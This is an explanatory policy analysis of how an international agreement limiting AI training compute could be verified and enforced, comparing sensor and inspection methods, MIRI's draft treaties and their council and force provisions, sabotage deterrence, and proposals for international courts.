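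Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the cables between chips instead of interpreting the traffic. B could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. Such a group could answer text questions but could not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors and cameras could confirm the arrangement without seeing any of B's code. Judges would find this evidence easy to follow, since it shows what the machines could not have done. But slow connections would also hamper some permitted work, such as generating video, and new training methods might need less traffic.

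### Declarations and re-running

Under most proposals, B would have to declare what its chips do. A declaration proves little by itself, but it commits B to claims that monitors can test. The monitors need to know only that the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden run, not what every chip did.

B's 20,000 chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about fourteen and a half days. If monitors could account for 95 per cent of that time, the unexplained remainder would be about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the limit. But remainders of that size would add up to a forbidden run in nine or ten months, so the agreement should state the period over which monitors add them up.

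Inspectors could test a declared training run by taking a saved copy of the partly trained model, running the declared code on the declared data for a short stretch and comparing the result with the next saved copy. They need to re-run only a small random sample of stretches. If a tenth of the declared stretches were false and re-running a false one reliably exposed it, 30 re-runs would have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of catching at least one.

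In practice a re-run is less decisive. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the same calculation can give slightly different results, and inspectors may have to accept near matches. Researchers have not fully ruled out that forged records could pass the test. B would also have to bring its model and code, which are among its most valuable secrets, to a computing centre that both states trust, and nobody has built such a centre.

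When the records are checked depends on how often states submit declarations. Baker and colleagues write that states could do this every few months or every few days, at a cost roughly proportional to the frequency. With quarterly declarations, B could finish its run and copy the model before anyone checked the records.

### What chips could certify

The chips could in theory provide the most direct evidence. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software could make the chip sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Another feature, Confidential Computing, could let A run an agreed test on B's model without seeing the model. The UK's AI Security Institute has already tried such confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic.

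Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the security features of Intel and AMD products in 2024. Replacing four million H100s with safer chips would cost about $120 billion. It would be cheaper to put a small trusted processor next to each existing chip, inside a sealed case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

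Judges might see only a certificate or an automatic test result showing whether a run was compliant. This would protect B's secrets but make it hard for B to contest a wrong result. If a company in A's country had designed the chip, B could claim that the chip contained a back door. The two states should examine the equipment together before any dispute and agree in the treaty how much weight its results carry. Otherwise the judges would have to settle an engineering dispute before deciding whether there was a breach.

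### Inspectors, staff and spies

Inspectors are the most practical source of evidence today. Scher and Thiergart estimate that inspectors could be counting chips and checking their identity numbers in under a year, and installing cameras soon after. In the START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed to let inspectors continuously watch what left certain missile plants. B's officials could accompany the inspectors, so both sides would know how the evidence was collected. But if the inspectors arrived after the run, they might find only chips and whatever logs B had kept.

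Refusing entry can also count as evidence. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define non-cooperation as itself a breach, as the IAEA Board in effect did with North Korea. For weaker signs, they suggest that monitors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely and request more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, monitors could demand a shutdown of the machines during the investigation. In B's case, the electricity bill would justify asking for an explanation, while alarms from thousands of sensors might justify a shutdown.

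People can reveal facts that instruments cannot detect, such as who ordered the run and whether B's government knew. Without such testimony, A might be able to prove only that B's supervision was poor. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computing. A government would struggle to keep that many people quiet, although a secret project might use fewer, and AI may take over some of their work.

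Baker and colleagues propose regular, private meetings between monitors and all relevant employees. If every meeting were the same length, a whistleblower would not stand out. A reward might encourage people to speak, but also to make false accusations, so monitors would pay only after confirming a claim independently. Judges would also want confirmation, as they did for the hearsay in *Corfu Channel*, so an engineer would help most by telling inspectors which machines to examine.

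Interviews work differently, because contradictions may expose a false story even if nobody intends to reveal the truth. How often they would succeed is unknown. A's spies might learn more than either method would reveal, and their findings could guide inspectors. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

### Training, running and forecasting

Running a finished model, called inference, uses its parameters without changing them. An agreement may forbid a large training run but allow unlimited inference, so monitors need to tell training from inference.

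Training and inference are harder to separate in modern development because developers can train a model on text that it or another model generated. Baker and colleagues note that generating such text may become a growing part of training. On a sensor, it would look like ordinary inference. The agreement should specify whether it counts towards the limit, since a developer could otherwise leave much of the computation out of the total.

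B's weather defence raises a similar problem. If B claimed to run conventional simulations, a sensor reading that indicated training would be strong evidence that it was lying, but the same reading would be consistent with a claim that B was training a neural network to forecast storms. In that case, monitors would have to re-run part of the training or examine the model to see what it does.

Costs are a rough check on such a story. Baker and colleagues say it would look suspicious if a large AI company claimed to spend $1 billion on weather simulations. At about $2 per chip per hour, a price they use elsewhere, B's two weeks would cost about $13 million. A national weather service could plausibly spend that, so the cost would not help A much.

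### Why a FLOP limit weakens

Limits on training computation have practical appeal because FLOP are easier to estimate than danger, and a state can calculate them before a run begins. Scher and Thiergart use the size of a training run as a rough proxy for risk, but they do not expect the proxy to remain good enough.

The main reason is that better algorithms achieve the same result with less computation. If an improvement cut the computation needed to a tenth, B could train an equally capable model with 10²⁴ FLOP. That run would be legal under the agreement and need only 2,000 chips for two weeks. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, or let it spend more computation on each answer, and a limit on the main run doesn't cover either.

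The parties could lower the limit as algorithms improve, but that would make monitoring harder. A site with 2,000 chips draws about 2 megawatts, well below the size that satellites reliably find, and it looks like many other commercial buildings. Under the lower limit, the 5 per cent of unexplained time at a declared site with 20,000 chips would be enough for a forbidden run in about a month. Spreading training over several smaller sites makes monitoring harder still, and Scher and Thiergart think monitors may have to watch fairly small data centres for that reason.

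There is also no agreement on the initial limit. Of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four give figures, and these would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ FLOP, in MIRI's draft, to 10²⁷ FLOP. A court could apply any of these thresholds, but it could not infer that a run was dangerous just because it exceeded one. If the parties later lower the limit, they should also say what happens to runs already under way, so that a lawful run does not become a breach partway through.

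Another option is to slow the improvement of algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check that scientists are not doing banned research, including research that would undermine the monitoring system. These checks would be much more intrusive than watching chips, because an algorithm takes up almost no space and the evidence is largely in people's notes and conversations.

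Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed amount of computation can remain a suitable limit indefinitely. They see monitoring as a way to track the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against what those systems can do. This is a reasonable argument for a FLOP limit, but only in an agreement whose parties expect to revise it often.

### The sceptics

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that meaningful verification is "almost impossible against an adversary regime". According to their footnote, the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument, and they edited it. They point out that the same model can draft a legal brief and a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could count. They add that computing time, model parameters and engineering talent are poorly suited to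 inspections or ceilings, and that companies' secrecy about their models rules out effective checks.

Their political argument is that China would cheat while American law held American companies to the agreement. They compare this with German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms control treaties. They want the United States to deny China chips and other technology without any agreement.

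The example of the legal brief and the email is about how people use a model, so it is not an argument against a limit on training. Computing time is also easier to measure than Dodge and Hochberg suggest, at least where monitors can attach sensors. They are right about the parameters, which anyone can copy in hours, so monitors concentrate on chips.

Smuggling gives Dodge and Hochberg a better argument. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. If smugglers can evade export controls, they could probably evade a chip registry too. But Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on tracking chips, including those already sold. An agreement could at least give inspectors access to Chinese data centres, which American export officials cannot demand on their own.

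The expectation that China would cheat is a reason to monitor an agreement, but it does not show that monitoring would fail. The sceptics' historical cases are mostly about what happened after violations were detected. By the sceptics' own account, the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew Germany was violating it and did not act. Better sensors would not have fixed that failure to act, and they would not fix it under an AI agreement either.

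Baker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), reads the history more optimistically and argues that, with certain preparations, verifying AI rules would be no harder than verifying nuclear arms control has been. Most of those preparations have yet to happen. In early 2025 Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems on their list were receiving little or no work, and the sensor tests of 2026 fell far short of the conditions in a hall with 20,000 chips. If A and B signed their agreement now, they would have to rely mainly on inspectors, chip records and people willing to talk.

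## Draft AI agreements that leave the decision to a council

Evidence from inspectors and chip records is of little use until somebody judges it. Koopmanschap and Barten divide an AI agreement into its rules, the institution that settles disputes and penalises violations, and the technical means of checking compliance. They study only the technical means. MIRI's researchers have tried to write all three parts. Their two drafts from 2025 are the most detailed so far, and both let a council of governments decide whether the agreement has been broken.

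The first, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September 2025 on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) revised it that November in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Both texts aim to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The September drafters say they are not well versed in international law, and both texts are meant as illustrations for negotiators to change.

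### What would count as a breach

Both drafts ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the limit that A and B agreed to in the invented case. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP are legal under monitoring, and smaller ones need no permission. Further training of models that existed before the agreement may not exceed 10²³ FLOP. With its 20,000 chips, B would pass the monitoring threshold in about 21 minutes and the ban threshold in about 35 hours.

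The drafts also forbid keeping a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a declared and monitored site. B's building near the dam would therefore break the agreement whatever its chips computed. Inspectors would only have to count the chips, an advantage the Baruch Plan also had.

Claiming to forecast storms would not help B much either. The definition of a training run covers any process that adjusts an AI's parameters, so a neural network for weather counts unless the technical body has authorised an exception. Under Article II, the parties must also assume that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at creating ASI. The council therefore doesn't have to argue about B's intentions, but this assumption has an alarming effect when combined with the article on force.

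### How the two drafts differ

The September treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with the same three bodies as the OPCW. The November agreement has no conference of all parties. The United States and China would lead a coalition, be the only members of its first council and share a technical body. The table compares Articles III, XI and XII, and the rules elsewhere that affect who decides.

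| Subject | September treaty | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 15: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected for two years | The United States and China, with room for others |
| Council votes | Majority, with a quorum of two thirds; two thirds to appoint or recall the Director-General | Consensus on all "proactive" decisions; no quorum |
| Conference of all parties | Meets at least yearly, elects the ten members and considers compliance matters | None, only a review conference every three years |
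| Parties outside the council | One vote each in the conference | Selected ones may join debates and see sensitive information |
| Technical body's proposals | Need a majority of the council | Any council member can veto them |
| Director-General's emergency changes to limits | Lapse after 30 days without a majority | Lapse after 30 days without consensus |
| Budget | All parties pay | Council members pay |
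| Challenge inspections | Majority | Consensus |
| Disputes (Article XI) | Secretariat assists the council | Technical body assists; same deadlines and remedies |
| End of a Protective Action (Article XII) | The agency can certify that the threat is over | The coalition can |
| Review of a Protective Action | Council reviews it and reports to the conference | Council reviews it |
| Amendments | Any party can block them | Take effect once the council agrees |

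The November text also mostly replaces statements that parties "shall" do something with statements that they do it. Lawyers usually read "shall" as a sign of a binding duty, so a government could later argue that the softer wording was deliberate.

The last row of the table matters most to smaller states, because under the November agreement two governments could rewrite every other party's obligations without a vote. Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that power over the agreement should reflect power in AI, and that fewer members can respond faster. They also give each of the two governments a say over every party's medium-sized training runs, which need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. In the September version, a run counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period.

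### From complaint to finding

Article XI of both drafts sets out the procedure for a dispute:

1. A party notifies the party it suspects, and tells the Director-General and the council.
2. The suspected party acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and gives an explanation within five days.
3. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complaining party can turn to the council and ask for a challenge inspection.
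4. The council shares what it knows, and may ask the technical staff to collect documents, hold closed sessions and suggest a solution.
5. If the council determines that there was a violation, it may impose extra monitoring or restrictions, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions.

The drafters hope this is fast enough that governments will wait for a ruling before they resort to force. But the article sets deadlines only for the accused, so B could answer on time and the council could then debate for months without breaking any rule. The chips are also fast enough that B could cross the limit before the first deadline, when it must acknowledge the complaint.

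Inspections would be quick once the council had approved them. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows 108 hours. However, an inspection under the Convention goes ahead unless the council stops it, whereas an AI inspection needs the council's approval, by majority or, in the November draft, by consensus. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. Lists drawn up in advance should make that easier, but B could still object to every inspector A trusted.

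Article XI has no standard of proof and no appeal. The council does not have to give reasons, and the accused has no right to a hearing beyond its first explanation. These gaps matter more because the penalties could be heavy. A country that gave up its chips could lose most of its AI industry, while Syria's loss of its vote at the OPCW was a light penalty. However, the list of remedies does not mention deleting the forbidden model, which B might want to keep more than the chips.

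The council would also have to decide whom to blame. Baker and colleagues ask how anyone would establish whether a cloud provider or its customer caused a violation, and whether a government was behind it. They suggest that a host government could reasonably be expected to notice and report violations on its territory sooner than an international monitor would. Both drafts make it simpler to find that a party broke the agreement, because each party promises not to permit forbidden runs within its jurisdiction. The council could still treat a careless government more leniently than one that had ordered the run.

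### When the accused sits on the council

In both drafts, none of the articles on the council, inspections, disputes or force requires an accused member to stand aside. The consequences differ greatly between the two drafts.

Under the September rules, an accused great power has one vote in fifteen and no veto. As few as six governments could outvote it if ten attended and the majority counted only those present. This is an improvement on the Security Council, but it raises again the Soviet objection of 1946. China and Russia might expect to lose most votes on a council where the United States, Britain and France had permanent seats, and might therefore refuse to join.

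Under the November rules, the United States and China could each block any inspection, finding of breach or penalty directed at itself. The draft does not define a "proactive" decision, so one could argue that a finding of breach is not one, but the text has no other voting rule for it. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement states that the council governs by "unanimous consensus" and may serve as a "neutral arbitrator". The council could be fairly neutral in a dispute between Brazil and India, but in a dispute between the United States and China, its two members would be the accuser and the accused.

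A 1925 advisory opinion supports ignoring the vote of the accused even where a treaty does not address the question. Britain and Turkey disputed the frontier around Mosul before the Council of the League of Nations, which normally decided unanimously. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the ICJ, advised that the two could vote but that their votes did not count towards unanimity, because nobody can be judge in his own case. On a council of two, that principle would leave the accuser to decide alone. A rule that the accused must stand aside therefore works only if the council has other members, or if judges take over when a member is accused.

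The November draft seems to rely less on the council than on what the United States and China each learn for themselves. Each would run its own verification, and the technical body would have to give both countries all its information, unfiltered. If China blocked a finding, the United States would still have the evidence and could act on it. The older nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow worked similarly, with each side judging the other's compliance. The draft cites one of these, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, as an example of how agreements end. The United States left that treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty.

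So a blocked vote would push the accuser towards leaving the agreement or using force, even though Article I describes the dispute procedure as a way to minimise unnecessary Protective Actions.

### Protective Actions

Under Article XII, a party may use force before the council has made any finding. It needs "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is violating the agreement through activities aimed at ASI, or is about to. It may then sabotage the work by cyberattack, seize chips or bomb the hardware, as long as the action is necessary and proportionate. The attacking government is the first to judge whether these conditions are met.

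Force is meant to be the last resort, after measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. But the draft makes an exception for emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". A two-week training run is nearly always time-sensitive, so the exception could apply to most of the cases the article addresses.

The attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not annex territory or use the attack to overthrow a government. It must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions for stopping. It must stop when the agency or coalition certifies that the activity has ended, when the violator has verifiably given up the hardware, or when the attacker itself concludes that the threat has passed.

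In return, the other parties promise not to treat a Protective Action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. They also agree that an action meeting the requirements is not aggression and does not justify using force. The council reviews the attack afterwards. If it was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, the attacker faces the remedies in Article XI. Neither article mentions compensation for a state bombed by mistake.

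This promise protects only attacks that meet the requirements, and nobody can be sure that an attack met them until the review is over. But B's generals would have to decide within minutes whether they were allowed to shoot back. In the November version, an attacker on the council could also block the review. It could presumably also veto the technical body's certificate that the threat had ended, and so keep bombing until it was satisfied.

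The standard of proof is low for the stakes. The OPCW's members had to vote before they could suspend Syria's rights, but a party to MIRI's agreement could bomb a data centre on credible evidence without a vote. Because of the presumption in Article II, that party would only need evidence that B had trained a model above the limit without permission, not that B wanted superintelligence.

The drafters reply that governments will attack a rival they believe is about to endanger everyone, whatever an agreement says. Written rules make the threat clearer, which may deter violators, and limit what attackers may do. Waiting could also be worse than a mistaken strike if superintelligence is as deadly as the drafters believe. These are serious points. The public statement and the bar on territorial gains are better than no rules, and a state that ignored them would be easier to condemn.

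The drafters set the threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP because that is below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous, given the algorithms of 2025. Such a cautious limit makes sense for triggering inspections and fines, but much less sense for triggering air strikes, because by the drafters' own estimate a run slightly above it would probably be harmless. The requirement of necessity might rule out such a strike, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether the strike was necessary.

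### Could the parties make such attacks legal?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except with the Security Council's authority or in self-defence against an armed attack. Because the Charter prevails over other treaties, the parties to an AI agreement cannot make bombing lawful by agreeing to it. The General Assembly also lists bombing another state as an act of aggression. A promise in an AI agreement would not bind the judges of an international court.

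Force that a state has accepted does not violate its rights, and governments often invite foreign troops onto their territory. A lawyer could therefore defend the agreement by arguing that the target has consented. But many lawyers think that consent must exist when the force is used, and a state under attack has usually withdrawn it. The International Law Commission also holds that consent cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that no treaty may override it, and the ban on aggression is generally considered such a norm.

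Cyprus shows how a state can use permission granted in advance. In a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the island's constitution, and each reserved the right to act alone, but only to restore it. Turkey relied on that clause when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta. Lawyers still argue over whether the clause permitted force, and Turkish troops remain in the north of the island. Article XII of the draft AI agreement forbids permanent occupation, but the Cyprus treaty also limited the purpose of any action, and Turkey did not need an impartial body to approve its interpretation before it acted.

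The drafters rest Article XII on self-defence instead, and write that it may require "pre-emptive actions". The law on pre-emptive force is disputed. On the strictest reading, a state must wait until an attack begins. Many governments accept force against an imminent attack. They often cite Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, who wrote after British forces destroyed the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837 that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time to deliberate. A UN panel took a similar view in 2004, but said that a state facing a more distant danger should go to the Security Council.

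A training run does not fit easily into any of these views. It attacks nobody while it is running, and the catastrophe that MIRI fears would be an accident that also killed the people of B. In 1946 the Americans wanted to close a similar gap by widening the definition of an armed attack. MIRI asserts a right of self-defence without closing the gap.

The precedents they cite do not close it either: the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases show that states carry out such attacks, but not whether the attacks were legal. They omit the closest case, Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Israel justified on the ground that Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter, with even the United States voting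 in favour.

Some of the milder measures are easier to justify legally. If B was in breach, a cyberattack that only spoiled a computation might qualify as a countermeasure, although states disagree about when a cyberattack amounts to force. Bombing could not qualify, because countermeasures may not involve force. The drafters could therefore leave the milder measures to each party and require a finding of breach, or at least B's refusal of an order to shut down, before anyone used force.

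### States outside the agreement

Article XII applies to everyone, including states that never signed. A treaty cannot impose duties on a state without its consent, so a non-party that trained a model of 10²⁵ FLOP would not have breached the agreement. It would keep its full right to defend itself against an attack and to ask its allies for help. Any allies that were parties would have promised not to punish the attacker, but they might also have promised in an older treaty to defend the victim.

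A party may withdraw from the agreement with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, it can still face Protective Actions, even though any consent it gave by joining would clearly have ended.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice for withdrawal. He imagines an outsider that suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up, and notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. With a longer notice period, the parties would still be bound when the outsider caught up. But a short period would also let a state that expected to lose before the council escape its obligations sooner. To prevent this, the agreement could let the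 council finish any case that began before the notice ran out.

Finke is less confident than MIRI about enforcement. Unless states gain technical control over each other's chips, he expects violations to lead to ordinary sanctions or a referral to the Security Council. He thinks the main consequence for great powers would be damage to their reputation. If he is right, a reasoned and credible finding would matter more than the list of penalties, and the provisions for making such a finding are the weakest part of both MIRI drafts.

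### A treaty without a decider and a pause without a finding

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti 2023) also bans AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulates those above 10²¹, but it has no council. Its parties would only promise to negotiate about an agency later. Governments would report to the Security Council people or groups suspected of building highly dangerous systems. If two states disagreed about the treaty, they would consult and settle the matter by peaceful means of their own choice, as Article 33 of the UN Charter provides. There is no deadline, so B could consult until the training was over.

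The more useful idea in Miotti's draft is that each state must prepare and regularly test a plan for halting a training run on its territory before or immediately after the run crosses the limit. Such a plan would work well against a company that broke the rules, but would do nothing against a government that wanted the run to continue.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, under which large training runs are legal if they pass inspection. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and its management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if the risks were unacceptable, without anyone having to find that a state had broken the treaty. This makes a pause easier to order and to accept,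 and it follows Röling's idea of acting on danger rather than guilt.

The institutes would need a reliable way to recognise danger, which Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge is far off. They quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. Righetti, a researcher they discuss, wants tests that would clearly convince politicians that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and a co-author want the developer to show that it is safe. Because the tests are so immature, the first approach would rarely lead to a pause, while the second might lead to one almost every time.

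The institutes are also parts of governments, so the American institute would face pressure at home when judging American companies, as would a Chinese institute when judging Chinese ones. Finke's worry about expert councils applies here too. A government may weigh the risks differently from the experts, for example by caring more about unemployment than about rogue AI, and then resent their decision as a limit on its sovereignty. The MIRI drafts give their technical bodies a smaller version of the same power, letting them pause a monitored run that shows worrying behaviour. In the November draft, either great power can veto that pause.

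China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Its officials presented it mainly as a way to share technology and coordinate rules, and did not propose that it judge violations of a limit on training. Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, goes further in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). He proposes his own treaty-based organisation, which would monitor compliance and settle disputes. States would first sign a general convention, then add stricter protocols as they came to agree, because he expects governments with different interests to deadlock otherwise.

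Huang does not specify who would find a breach or by what vote. He also confines the organisation to civil AI and leaves military systems to separate treaties, so a government could put its largest training run on an army base and deny that the organisation had any say over it. He does offer one modest device that could work without a judge, taken from civil aviation, where states that depart from an international standard must notify the others. He credits this openness with much of the system's success. It depends on states being willing to admit what they do, and they are more likely to admit to non-standard runway lighting than to a secret model.

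### Sabotage without a decision

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes an alternative that needs no agreement. It is called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack power plants or data centres if that failed. The threat of sabotage would deter each state from trying. The paper argues that the great powers are already in roughly this position.

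No procedure could be faster, because A would not have to share its intelligence, persuade a council or wait for B's explanation. B could not veto anything either. Because a spoiled training run may look like a technical fault, B's leaders might be able to ignore it without losing face.

But deterrence works only if each side knows what will provoke an attack, and a bid for dominance is much harder to recognise than a missile launch. A might strike a weather centre, or mistake a routine upgrade for a race to superintelligence. B could invite A's inspectors in, but it would have no body to hear its defence. If B did not know who had sabotaged it, it might retaliate against the wrong country. The strategy favours states with strong cyber forces, and rewards those that hide their machines or bury them deep enough to survive an attack. The legal objections to Article XII also apply to this strategy,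 which lacks the article's limits on the attacker and its provision for later review.

Shared control over the chips would be a less violent way to act without a finding. The MIRI drafters mention switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's data centres, and chips that would need licences from several countries to keep running. Finke describes a similar system in which the parties hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure. If A withheld its key on a false suspicion and the shutdown could be reversed, B would lose computing time rather than a building. But A could also threaten to withhold its key in a dispute about something else, so the parties would still need someone to decide whether a shutdown was justified. The keys also would not work on smuggled chips that lacked the locks, and B would probably use such chips in an undeclared building.

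## Proposals for courts to judge AI developers and states

A council like MIRI's has power over governments, but private companies do most AI training. If a company had rented the building near the dam, the council could tell B to stop the company, but only B's courts could judge the company's directors. The company might also have investors in a third country and engineers in a fourth.

Pearce, a legal researcher at the Australian National University, argues that drafters should study the International Criminal Court as well as the nuclear and chemical inspectorates. He worries that a company could train a model unlawfully in one country and profit from it in another. A national regulator can inspect data centres in its own country, but it cannot reasonably review everything the company does abroad. He wants some international oversight of developers, with penalties comparable to the fines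 in the EU's AI Act.

The loophole is real, since a company can easily move a finished model abroad. A simpler remedy than a shared court would be for each party to recognise the others' findings, so that a model banned in one country could not be sold in the others. That works among governments that trust each other's courts, but the United States is unlikely to accept a Chinese court's ruling against an American company. A shared court would at least give both countries a say in choosing the judges.

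Pearce does not propose sending AI cases to the ICC itself. He thinks governments would probably never agree to it, people may see the crimes the court already tries as far worse than an oversized training run, and the court already draws plenty of criticism for its current work. He also concedes that it tries only individual people.

Governments chose to exclude companies from the ICC's jurisdiction. France proposed at Rome in 1998 that the court be able to try them, but the proposal did not win enough support, partly because many legal systems did not recognise corporate criminal liability. Another international court, the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, convicted a media company of contempt in 2016 and fined it €6,000.

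Trying a company's directors instead has an older precedent in the Nuremberg trials after the Second World War, where American judges tried 23 directors and managers of the chemical company IG Farben. The judges convicted 13, mainly for plunder and slave labour, but acquitted all 23 of preparing aggressive war because the prosecutors had not shown that the defendants knew of Hitler's plans. An AI company's staff could raise the same defence if they had built a model without knowing what their government wanted it for. Imprisoning a director would also leave the model in place.

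### National courts first

Pearce's most practical suggestion is to borrow the ICC's principle of complementarity. The ICC leaves a case to national courts if they are genuinely dealing with it. It may step in if they do nothing, or if the state is unwilling or unable to pursue the case properly. A state counts as unwilling if it holds sham proceedings to protect the suspect or delays without good reason.

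Under an AI agreement with this rule, B's own regulator and courts would deal first with a company that had broken the limit. B would accept that more readily than a foreign court, and B's police can seize machines. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, recommends a similar arrangement, with binding national law wherever frontier laboratories operate and international verification only for the most capable systems.

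National governments can also move quickly. After the American AI company Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using it and the related model Mythos. Anthropic had to disable both, according to Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*. No international court could have done that. But the United States was pursuing its own security interests, and a government bound by a treaty would sometimes have to act against its own interests.

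Complementarity gives a guilty government an easy way to stall. After the ICC's prosecutor opened an investigation into killings in the Philippines' war on drugs, the government asked him in November 2021 to defer to its own inquiries. The court's judges found those inquiries inadequate and let him resume in January 2023. B could open its own inquiry into the building near the dam and finish dozens of two-week runs during a delay that long.

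The drafters could avoid this by applying complementarity only to guilt and penalties. International judges could order a pause at once, and B's courts would then have the first chance to try the company. Complementarity also depends on the suspect being separate from the state. If B's government ordered the run, its courts would have to judge their own government, so the case should go straight to the international court.

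### Cooperation from governments that dislike the court

The ICC has no police, so Part 9 of the Rome Statute requires member states, when the court asks, to arrest and hand over suspects, search premises, produce documents and freeze assets. Pearce recommends these duties as a model because the evidence and the people in an AI case may be in several countries. He writes that even a strict court would be powerless if it could not compel help from third parties.

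The Rome Statute lets a state resist disclosing documents that would harm its national security. That exception would matter much more in an AI case, because B would claim it for almost every log. If a member of the court refuses to cooperate, the judges can only report it to the other members or, in cases the Security Council referred, to the Council. They reported Mongolia to the other members after it received Putin in September 2024 without arresting him. States that haven't joined the court have no general duty to help.

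The arrest of Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president, shows how much enforcement depends on domestic politics. He had taken the Philippines out of the International Criminal Court and refused to cooperate with it. Prospect's *Europe must step up to defend the ICC* recounts that his successor reversed that policy after a political falling-out, and that police arrested Duterte in March 2025 and put him on a plane to The Hague within hours. His trial opened in November 2026. Warrants therefore keep some value for years, but an AI agreement would need help as soon as the judges asked for it.

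The politics have worsened since Pearce wrote. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned the ICC as an institution, having earlier sanctioned individual judges and prosecutors. Prospect calls this a financial death sentence, though the article's author belongs to an organisation that is suing over the earlier sanctions. About six weeks later Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen that the ICC and other international institutions "must not abuse their jurisdiction". An AI agreement would need at least the United States and China.

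On the day of that statement, the ICJ found Myanmar responsible for genocide against the Rohingya, seven years after The Gambia sued. So the courts in The Hague still decide grave cases against governments that resist them. But an AI agreement that sent its cases to the ICC would face that court's existing opponents, while a new tribunal could start without them. Pearce himself advises drafters to study the disputes over sovereignty, regional bias and legitimacy in the ICC's history.

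### Is building superintelligence a crime against humanity?

A ban on superintelligence could in principle rest on an existing crime. The preamble of the September draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website expresses alarm that developing superintelligence would kill everyone. If that is true, a person who deliberately builds it might seem to be committing a crime against humanity. Charging that crime would let prosecutors avoid the exclusions that the ICC's members adopted at Kampala for the crime of aggression. The court could then try an American or Chinese developer for acts in a data centre on a member's territory.

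Under Article 7 of the Rome Statute, a crime against humanity is an act such as murder or extermination, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. The attack does not have to be military, but it must involve repeated acts and follow the policy of a state or an organisation. The accused must also know about the attack.

These conditions are usually met by harm that has already happened, as in a recent case. In October 2026, after missiles had hit power stations and people had lost their heating, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russia's strikes on Ukraine's energy system were a crime against humanity. Homeland Security News Wire's *WORLD ROUNDUP Trump’s Axis of Ignorance* reports that Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, examined each element of the crime and agreed, to the extent that the strikes had hit civilian heat and power facilities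 that were not military objectives.

Training a model harms nobody while it is under way. A prosecutor could call the release of a deadly system an attack, but only after the release, and according to MIRI no court would exist by then. The Rome Statute also punishes attempts if the accused has taken a substantial step towards the crime, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that the accused intended to commit it.

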